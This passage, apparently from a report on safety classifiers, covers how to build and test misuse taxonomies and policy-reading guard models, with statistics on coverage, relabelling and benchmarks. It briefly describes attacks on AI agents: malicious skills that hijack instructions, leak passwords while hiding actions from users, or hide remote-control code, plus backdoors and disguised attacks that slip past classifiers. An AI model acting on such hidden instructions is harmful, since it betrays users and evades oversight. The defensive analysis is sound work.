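Agreement figures often leave out whether two coders found the same cases, which is a large source of disagreement. In the review of attacks on agents, one coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 appeared on both lists. Truong-Le and colleagues could compare classes for 159 of these. The coders chose the same class for 125 of the 159, or 79%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75.

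The two lists contained 367 different records, so both coders had found an attack and put it in the same class for only 34% of them. Some of the mismatch must come from one coder splitting an attack into several records when the other kept it as one. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figure covers only the matched records, and they settled the rest by going back to the sources and applying fixed rules.

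A misuse team has the same problem when it asks people to find harmful episodes in long conversations. It should report how often coders found the same episode and how often they gave it the same label. It should also report agreement for each field. In the agent review, the two coders agreed on which part of a system a safeguard acts on in only 41% of records, so anyone reusing that field should rewrite its definition first.

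### Stopping by a rule

People building a taxonomy without a stopping rule are likely to stop when they run out of time or when the categories look tidy. Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective stopping conditions to choose from. For a misuse taxonomy, the three most important are that the builders have examined a representative sample of cases, that every category contains at least one case, and that they added, merged or split nothing in the last round.

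They add five conditions that require judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, distinguish cases well enough to be interesting, cover the subject, allow additions, and help explain the cases in it. The first two conflict because adding categories separates cases better but makes the taxonomy harder to use. Kundisch and colleagues note that other researchers have found the stopping conditions difficult to apply.

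A final round that doesn't change the taxonomy is also weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete if the round was small. If 20% of cases don't fit any category, there is still about an 11% chance that ten randomly chosen cases will all fit. A team can avoid stopping too early by deciding beforehand how many cases the final round must contain.

### Testing coverage on new cases

To calculate that number, suppose that a share p of all cases fits no category. The chance that n independent cases all fit is:

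(1 − p)^n

If the chance that n new cases all fit, (1 − p)^n, is below 5%, then a share of misfits as large as p is unlikely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 150 new cases all fit, the share that doesn't fit is probably below 3/150, or 2% (1.98% without the approximation). With one misfit among the 150, the limit rises to about 3.1%.

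Even if misfits make up at most 2% of cases, they could all be the same dangerous kind of attack. If one attack in 200 is of that kind, a sample of 150 has about a 47% chance of containing none. To show that misfits are probably below 0.1% of cases, the team would need to find none in about 3,000 cases.

The calculation also requires cases that are new, independent and representative of the misuse the classifier will face. New cases are needed because the makers will already have adjusted the categories to fit the cases they used for drafting. If the 150 cases come from 30 scam networks, and each network always does the same thing, the team has in effect seen only 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%. Cases drawn only from banned accounts would not be representative.

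#### Coverage without much information

A taxonomy can cover every incident and still be of little use. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 133 incidents from a public database, and all of them fit into the taxonomy's nine domains. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar incidents that would not fit is about 2.3%. But 81 of the 133 went into a single domain, "Misuse", which includes deepfakes, disinformation, jailbreaks and employees' unapproved use of AI. That label is so broad that a developer of misuse classifiers would learn almost nothing from it.

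The test wasn't fully independent either, because Huwyler had used the same database to prioritise threats within each domain. Anyone building a taxonomy can also guarantee full coverage by adding an "other" category. Reports should therefore give the share of cases in "other" and in the largest category next to any coverage figure.

### A coverage test with 36 categories

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, May 2026) shows how these problems arise on a large scale. A skill is a package of instructions and code that someone installs to give an AI agent a new ability. Wu, Li and Liu scanned 49,943 skills from OpenClaw, a public registry, and found 250,706 deviations, meaning differences between what a skill declares and what it does.

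They then classified the likely intent behind the deviations using 36 categories in eight branches. They drew most of these from earlier research on malicious software packages, browser extensions and mobile apps. Fixed rules labelled some deviations, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the rest. Of the 163,754 labelled deviations, all but 27 (0.016%) had a code from the published table.

The 27 cases that didn't fit the taxonomy all involve hidden commercial interests. The classification used three codes for them that weren't in the table: undisclosed billing by third parties (19 cases), deceptive promotion (5), and undisclosed commissions for referring customers (3). The designed categories covered mining and stealing cryptocurrency, but not skills that earn their makers undisclosed commissions. A developer could add one category for hidden commercial interests, which would be more useful than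 three tiny ones.

The 0.016% leaves out two larger groups. Wu and colleagues classified 8,004 deviations (4.9%) as ambiguous, and these count as covered even though the classifier didn't establish whether they were malicious. Another 86,952 have no intent label, and nearly all of these were outliers that an earlier step had set aside because they didn't resemble enough other deviations. Unusual cases are the most likely to need a new category. If 1% of the unlabelled deviations needed one, about 870 would not fit the taxonomy.

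No human checked the intent labels either. Two annotators reviewed 150 deviations, but they judged whether the evidence showed that a skill had a certain capability, such as reading passwords. Their review supports the capability analysis but doesn't show whether the classifier recognised intent correctly.

#### What an empty category means

Seven of the 36 categories stayed empty: ransomware, sabotage, phishing content, ad injection, mapping a company's internal systems, preparing infrastructure for a later attack, and "capability escalation". Under Nickerson and colleagues' rule, the taxonomy's makers should find a case for each or delete it. The rule makes sense for mobile applications, but a company might want to keep a category for ransomware even if nobody has yet put ransomware in a skill.

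How to handle an empty category depends on why it is empty, and the reasons here probably differ. Ransomware may have been absent, since one of the fixed rules checked specifically for signs of it. Ad injection comes from research on browser extensions and may not suit agent skills. "Capability escalation" is defined as acquiring permissions beyond those declared, which could describe many of the deviations in the study. It is probably empty because other categories fitted the same cases more precisely.

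Taxonomy makers can delete a category whose cases other categories now cover, and keep a rare but serious one with a note that it has no real examples. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do something similar in their audits, leaving a visible empty slot when they know of a way that a risk can arise but have no test for it. With such a note, a classifier's users would know that nobody has measured its recall on that category.

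Categories with very few examples can also be a problem. Six of the 36 categories contained 88.9% of the labelled deviations, and "documentation error" alone contained 38.2%. The other 30 shared about 11%, so the taxonomy's eight branches may make better training labels than all 36 categories.

### Checking for overlap

To measure overlap, coders can mark every category that fits a case before choosing the best one. Categories that are often marked together need a clearer boundary, or need to be merged or coded as separate dimensions. If coders record only their final choice, overlap shows up as disagreement and is harder to diagnose. Wu and colleagues' annotators both reached definite answers on twelve deviations but disagreed with each other. In all twelve, they agreed about what the skill did and differed only on which capability it counted as.

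A priority rule can hide overlap between categories in the results without removing it. Wu and colleagues put 15 rules in a fixed order and gave each deviation the label of the first rule it matched. If a skill told an agent to send passwords to a stranger and hide its actions from the user, the order of the rules could determine which of the two behaviors was labeled.

The order of the rules can also create findings. The first rule labels any deviation that involves manipulative instructions as "instruction hijacking", which is one of the malicious categories. Wu and colleagues later report that 96% of the deviations involving such instructions were malicious and call this a striking signal, but most of that result probably follows from the rule. Similarly, all 19 backdoor attacks in the review of attacks on agents began with a trigger, but Truong-Le and colleagues point out that this partly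 reflects how they defined a backdoor.

Developers can check whether a taxonomy's definitions alone guarantee a result. If they do, the result describes the taxonomy and gives no evidence about attackers.

### Checking stability over time

Coders may drift in how they apply a definition, and attackers may change what they do. A team can check for drift by having coders reclassify some cases a few months later without seeing their earlier answers. It can check whether the categories still suit current attacks by building the taxonomy from cases before a certain date, then classifying later cases without changing the taxonomy.

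Recent taxonomies have aged quickly. Marchal and colleagues studied cases up to March 2024, and most of the tactics involve fake people, images and text. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover AI agents, and by early 2026 they were consulting another 20 experts to extend it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues record which version of their taxonomy each test used, because they have since broadened and renamed some categories. One result about leaks of personal information uses version 2.0.0, so comparing it directly with a result under the broader category in version 3.0.0 would be misleading.

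Coders may report few misfits over time because they are stretching old categories. All the activity of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic fitted MITRE ATT&CK, although the catalogue had no entry for an AI system that links the steps of an attack by itself. Asking coders how well each case fits, and whether its category leaves out something important, would reveal more than asking only whether it fits.

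### Testing whether the categories improve detection

A taxonomy can pass all these checks without improving a classifier. Nickerson and colleagues know of no way to prove in advance that a taxonomy is useful; they can only see whether people use it. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy meets that criterion, since the European standards body ETSI chose it as the basis for a reporting standard. ETSI's choice is good evidence that organisations want the taxonomy's fields, but little evidence that the taxonomy improves detection, which requires an experiment to test.

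Wu and colleagues came close to running one. Their detector for malicious skills first lists each skill's declared and actual capabilities, using a second taxonomy of 29 capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 then uses the list to judge the skill, and a fixed rule overrides its verdict if the list contains a sufficiently serious threat. For comparison, the same model audited the skills without the list or the override.

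| Method | Malicious skills caught (of 404) | Real malicious skills caught (of 44) | Harmless skills flagged (of 502) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Model with capability list and override | 93% | 64% | 2.2% |

Of the 404 malicious skills, 44 are real and the rest are synthetic. One real skill was described as a presentation editor, but a single line in a large file opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. The model classified the skill as safe both with and without the list, but the override caught it because it ran disguised, undeclared code.

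The categories made that rule possible, so this is some evidence that they help. But the better system also had software that traced data through the code, and it accepted more false alarms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. A different set of categories might also have worked just as well.

A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice on the same examples, changing only the categories. Both versions should use the same safe-or-unsafe labels, because relabelling under a new taxonomy also corrects old mistakes, and that alone can improve a classifier. The developer would set each version's threshold so that both have the same false positive rate, then compare their recall on examples from sources not used in training. A third version, with the malicious examples sorted into random groups of the same sizes, would show whether sensible categories work better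 than arbitrary ones.

New categories might still be useful if recall stays the same. They could help a company choose a response or identify which policy its classifier fails to enforce. A team with either aim should test directly whether the categories help, for example by timing reviewers as they look for a known fault.

### Do incident-based taxonomies copy the news?

A taxonomy built from reported incidents describes what people report, which may differ greatly from what attackers do. Several developers of these taxonomies acknowledge this problem. Marchal and colleagues suggest that fakes of real people may appear so often in their data because such fakes attract media attention. They found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves. In one, artists altered their pictures to spoil the training of models that copied their work, and in the other, someone released a chatbot without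 content restrictions. Every case of prompt injection and jailbreaking in their data came from research or testing.

Cyber misuse was almost absent too. Three of the 249 uses of a tactic in their table of goals served a cyberattack. Within two years, Anthropic had banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a 12-month period. Better models and more users must explain some of that difference, but a journalist is also far more likely to hear about a fake video of a politician than about someone asking a chatbot to fix malware.

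Other sources have different biases:

| Taxonomy | Source of cases | What the source favours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse tactics (2024) | News and social media | Visible harm to known people | Covert or dull preparation |
| AI security incidents (2024) | Experts and public databases | Problems that organisations expect to report | Incidents that companies keep private |
| Attacks on agents (2026) | Mostly research papers | New attacks that work in a demonstration | Ordinary crime |
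| Intent of agent skills (2026) | One public registry | Everything online when the researchers looked | Harm that leaves no trace in the files |

The registry scan avoids part of the problem because skills entered the data without anyone having to report them. The closest equivalent for a misuse classifier would be a random sample of live traffic. But if 100 in every million conversations are malicious, finding 150 malicious ones would require searching about 1.5 million, and a classifier or reader would still have to recognise them.

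Bias in incident reports usually distorts the apparent size of categories more than the list of categories. One report is enough to show that a kind of misuse exists, but even hundreds may not show how common it is. Developers can therefore use incident reports to draft categories but should be wary of using them to decide how many training examples each category gets.

A second source can greatly reduce the chance of missing a category. Suppose that a kind of misuse occurs 50 times a year and that each occurrence has a 2% chance of reaching the news. The chance that none does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If company investigators independently have a 5% chance of noticing each occurrence, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 8%, and the chance that both sources do is about 3%. But news stories often start from company reports, in which case the two sources aren't independent and the second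 adds less.

Categories drafted from theory can fill some of the remaining gaps, because a taxonomy's makers can consider what an attacker would need to do even if nobody has reported it. But theory also comes from past experience. The research behind Wu and colleagues' taxonomy suggested ad injection, which they didn't find, and left out hidden commissions, which they did find. When an attack leaves no trace in any source, a category based on theory at least gives testers something to simulate, but they can only guess its share of real misuse.

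## Changing the categories after deployment

Even a well-tested taxonomy needs changes after the classifier is deployed. Attackers find new methods, and models gain abilities that nobody had needed rules for, such as carrying out a whole break-in as an agent. Companies also change their policies. For example, Anthropic blocked searches for software vulnerabilities on Fable 5 in June 2026 and allowed them on Fable 5.1 in September. Rules can also differ between products. Dating content may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for users under 18 (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*).

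A classifier trained on labelled examples keeps enforcing the old rules until its developers correct the labels and train it again.

### Relabelling and retraining

The amount of relabelling depends on which old labels the change makes wrong:

| Change | Labels that may now be wrong | What people need to reread |
|---|---|---|
| Add a category | "Safe" on examples that belong in it | Safe examples on related subjects |
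| Split a category | The category name, but not "unsafe" | Everything in the old category |
| Narrow a definition | "Unsafe" on examples the policy now allows | Everything in the category |
| Widen a definition | "Safe" on examples the policy now forbids | Safe examples near the old boundary |

Adding a category often takes the most work because the affected examples are scattered among all those labelled safe. Suppose a team writes 1,000 examples of a newly forbidden request and doesn't notice 300 similar ones already labelled safe in its data. About 23% of the 1,300 examples then have the wrong label, so, as with conflicting labels in pooled datasets, the classifier will score such requests near 0.77. If the operator needs a threshold of 0.9 to limit false alarms, the classifier will flag none of them.

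The team has to make the same corrections to the test set, or correct flags will count as false alarms. To see whether retraining helped, it has to run the old and new classifiers on the corrected test set. It also has to reset the threshold and retest the categories it didn't change, since the new examples can make detection worse there, as they did for MTK.

### Classifiers that read the policy

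Classifiers that read a written policy avoid this retraining. OpenAI says it can change a policy in production faster with Safety Reasoner, the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, than by retraining a classifier. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions for answering, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short examples close to the boundary.

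Developers have to train such a model on many policies. If every training example contained the same policy text, that text wouldn't help predict the label, and the model could learn to ignore it. Nandwana and colleagues at the gaming platform Roblox therefore kept the original categories of each public dataset they used instead of merging them into one taxonomy. They also varied the order in which their model, Roblox Guard 1.0, gave its label, category and reasoning, so that it wouldn't depend on one format.

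In *SingGuard* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group goes further by changing the rules for the same piece of content. The team widens a rule, adds an exemption or changes what evidence it requires, then relabels the content to match. For example, a question about opening a lock might break a rule against bypassing locks, but become acceptable once the rule exempts people locked out of their own homes. The team also hides some rules, rewords them and changes their titles. A model that has only memorised which subjects are dangerous will get many of these examples wrong.

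The models differ in what they output. Roblox Guard gives a yes-or-no verdict. The gpt-oss-safeguard models give their reasoning and an answer in whatever format the developer requests. SingGuard gives a verdict and the title of the broken rule, and it has three modes:

- **Fast:** the model answers immediately.
- **Slow:** the model goes through the rules one at a time, marks each as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a final answer.
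- **Hybrid:** the model gives a quick verdict and continues to the slow check only if its confidence is too low.

The hybrid mode calculates confidence from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

confidence = P(chosen verdict) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

The slow check is useful only if it can overturn the quick verdict. After outputting "unsafe", a model may produce reasoning that justifies that verdict. The team therefore rewarded the final answer during reinforcement learning and excluded the first word from the update.

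### How far performance falls under a new policy

A classifier can appear to follow a policy when it is applying what it learned in training. *LPG* tests for this by taking 30% of the unsafe examples in a benchmark called DynaBench and deleting the policy rules they break. The correct answer for these examples becomes "safe", so a classifier that ignores the policy will wrongly flag them.

The SingGuard team tested changes in both directions, with 500 examples of each situation. The table shows how often each model was right:

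| Situation | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by default, and a new rule forbids it | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe by default, but a new rule forbids it | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe by default, and no current rule forbids it | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe by default, but no current rule forbids it | 73.8% | 72.2% |

Average recall across the first two rows is 45% for the general model and 66% for SingGuard. Their false positive rates, from the last two rows, are 16% and 18%. SingGuard is better at enforcing new rules, but the default taxonomy still affects its verdicts. SingGuard missed 43% of the violations that only a new rule covered, compared with 24% of those that were also unsafe by default. The general model shows the same pattern, so safety training on a fixed taxonomy can't be the only cause.

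Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. Each pair consists of an unsafe image and an edited copy without the harmful element, for instance with a weapon turned into a camera. Policy 1 allows everything. Policy 5 forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe. The researchers trained a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time. The table shows accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others, out of 100:

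| Supervised training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The zeros occurred because every training label under policy 1 was "safe", and the model learned to give that answer. The result of training on policy 4 is more informative, because it lowered the score on policy 5 by 12 points. Training on policy 5 raised the score on that policy by 14 points and lowered the score on policy 1 by 7, while the other three scores changed little.

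Piao and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't generalise across policies. But much of the variation in the table existed before any training, partly because F1 depends on how many of the images are unsafe. Under policy 5, a classifier that flagged every image would get an F1 of 74, higher than the untrained model's. Their own best method, which uses reinforcement learning, averaged 49.4 over the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model. With so few images, that difference could easily be due to chance.

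The results for QwenGuard-7B, an existing image guard model, are stronger evidence. On the benchmark built for its own policy, it scored 84.6, compared with 57.1 for the untrained Qwen model. Averaged over the five new policies, it scored 32.8, below the untrained model's 48.7.

Roblox Guard has a similar weakness. It scored an F1 of 79.6 on a test of Roblox's own taxonomy, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. Nandwana and colleagues say they did not tune the model for this task, but 45% of its 384,233 training examples came from prompts that a model had written from Roblox's policy. Without those examples, its score fell to 20.3, while its scores on nine of eleven public benchmarks fell by less than 10 points. The score of 20.3 is probably a better guide to how the model would handle another company's unusual rules.

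OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once. According to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the correct label under every policy for 46.3% of inputs, and Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2%. This measure is demanding because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten.

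### Specialised detectors and general models

If a classifier has to cope with changing rules, a general language model might seem a better choice than a specialised detector. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argue for this. Their title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. They asked general models whether each prompt was harmful and compared the answers with those of detectors on the market:

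| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

(The paper's main table appears to swap the headings of the first two columns. The order here matches its results for each category of harm.)

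General models did much better overall, but the near-zero figures don't show that specialised training fails, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect tricks, not plain requests, while the general models were asked a broader question. On harmful requests for expert advice, Llama Guard 4 caught 47%, while the general models GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 caught 30% and 3%. The word "harmful" alone may not have made it clear to the general models that such advice counted. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which could favour it, although two experts reviewed the borderline and harmful ones.

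Models sometimes answered prompts that they had classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Running the same model as a separate check could therefore stop some misuse that the model fails to refuse.

Newer comparisons are less one-sided. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and records of agents' actions, and trained the model to treat all versions of a case alike. The table shows F1 out of 100 on two benchmarks with written policies and on ATBench, which contains long records of agents' actions:

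| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (fixed categories) | 59.5 | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (trained on policy violations) | 87.6 | 72.0 | 7.1 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (general) | 63.0 | 75.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 81.8 | 76.9 | 66.5 |

PolicyGuard-4B beats both general models on its own project's benchmark but fails almost completely on agent records. Neither general model fails that badly on any of the three benchmarks, but UniGuard, at a tiny fraction of their size, comes close to them on two. Varied training can apparently provide some of the flexibility that Mariaccia and colleagues attribute to general ability. General models can also be uneven. In *RePolicy* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 83.1 across six agent-safety benchmarks, but its individual scores ranged from 55.6 to 96.8.

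### Problems that a written policy doesn't solve

A classifier that reads a policy at the time of use avoids relabelling, but someone still has to write the policy, which is itself a taxonomy. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, for example, has separate numbered categories for promoting a stunt and explaining how to do it. In its guide, OpenAI calls defining such risks one of the biggest challenges developers face. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies to help.

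If the policy omits a kind of attack, a classifier that follows it will let the attack through. SingGuard, by design, can label a risk "safe" when no current rule covers it. A policy also can't supply missing facts, such as whether the person who wants a fake payroll email is really running a phishing test.

Vague wording causes misinterpretation. If a rule forbids "meaningful help with an attack", human labellers would disagree about "meaningful", and the training data would show their disagreements. A policy-reading model may instead settle on one interpretation and apply it to millions of requests. OpenAI's guide recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and testing a revised policy on sample content before introducing it. A team can then read the cases where the verdict changed, which is much faster than finding the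 problem after retraining.

The model's reasoning can help find a badly worded rule, but it isn't proof of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy.

Examples can also teach distinctions that written rules don't convey well. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) compared AI agents that had a policy in their instructions with a system that added a separate guard trained on examples of permitted and forbidden actions. The guard reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% and blocked fewer harmless actions. Some of that gain may come from having a separate guard rather than from training it on examples.

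#### The cost of reading

A long policy can describe more cases, but OpenAI's early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can handle about 10,000. OpenAI's guide recommends compressing each policy to 300 to 600 tokens when there are several. At that length, a company that combined 20 policies would need the model to read 6,000 to 12,000 tokens of rules with every message. Combining policies also causes what the guide calls a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, but checking them separately would take 20 runs per message.

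Careful reasoning takes time as well. On the SingGuard team's test of changing rules, the three modes performed as follows:

| Mode | Average accuracy | Time per example | Time for a million examples, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 72.0% | 0.43 seconds | 5 days |
| Hybrid | 73.8% | 0.67 seconds | 8 days |
| Slow | 74.2% | 7.28 seconds | 84 days |

The hybrid mode achieves most of the accuracy with little extra time. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To limit this computation, it uses small, fast classifiers to select content in areas such as biology and self-harm for Safety Reasoner to evaluate.

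A fast classifier trained on old categories may not pass a new kind of attack on to the policy-reading model. If it passes on 30% of the new attacks and the second model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 27%, and improving the written policy cannot raise that above 30%. Developers therefore need to test the fast classifier on every new category, and may still have to retrain it.

### Learning from production traffic

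Traffic from a deployed model shows developers which attacks people are attempting now. Developers usually have people review flagged conversations, add the corrected labels to the training data and retrain the classifier. This is efficient because attacks are far more common in flagged conversations than in ordinary traffic. But flagged conversations, like records of banned accounts, mostly contain the kinds of attack that the classifier already recognises.

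Retraining a classifier on its own confirmed detections can make a blind spot worse. Suppose that a million conversations include 60 openly malicious ones and 40 disguised ones, and that the classifier flags 54 of the open attacks and 2 of the disguised ones. Reviewers confirm all 56. The team then labels a random tenth of the unflagged conversations benign, including about 4 disguised attacks. Those mislabelled attacks hardly matter for ordinary requests, but the new data contains about twice as many disguised attacks labelled benign as labelled malicious.

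Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI studied how to choose production data for labelling. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples, used it to score 500,000 pieces of production text, and selected some for people to label. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The selected data also improved the classifier more than random data did in every category.

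Choosing traffic to review by its classifier score works less well for attacks that score close to zero, as the missed attacks in Biswas's tests did. A random sample of unflagged traffic gives every missed attack some chance of review, whatever its score. It can also turn up attacks that fit no existing category.

Random review of unflagged conversations is difficult because attacks are rare. In the example above, the classifier misses 44 attacks in a million conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 23,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed attack. Staff would also be reading the conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious, which requires strict limits on access.

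A company can find more attacks with the same effort by sampling sensitive subjects more heavily, as long as every conversation keeps some chance of selection. Suppose 50,000 unflagged conversations concern security and 950,000 don't, and reviewers read 5,000 from each group. A security conversation has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each missed attack found there represents about 10. Each one found in the other group represents 190. In general:

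estimated missed attacks = sum, over the attacks found, of (1 / chance of selecting that conversation)

If reviewers find three attacks in the security group and none in the other, the estimate is 30 attacks. But finding none is weak evidence, because by the rule of three, up to about 570 attacks could remain among the other 950,000 conversations. The company can narrow that range by continuing to sample every month and combining the results, as long as neither the attacks nor the classifier changes much.
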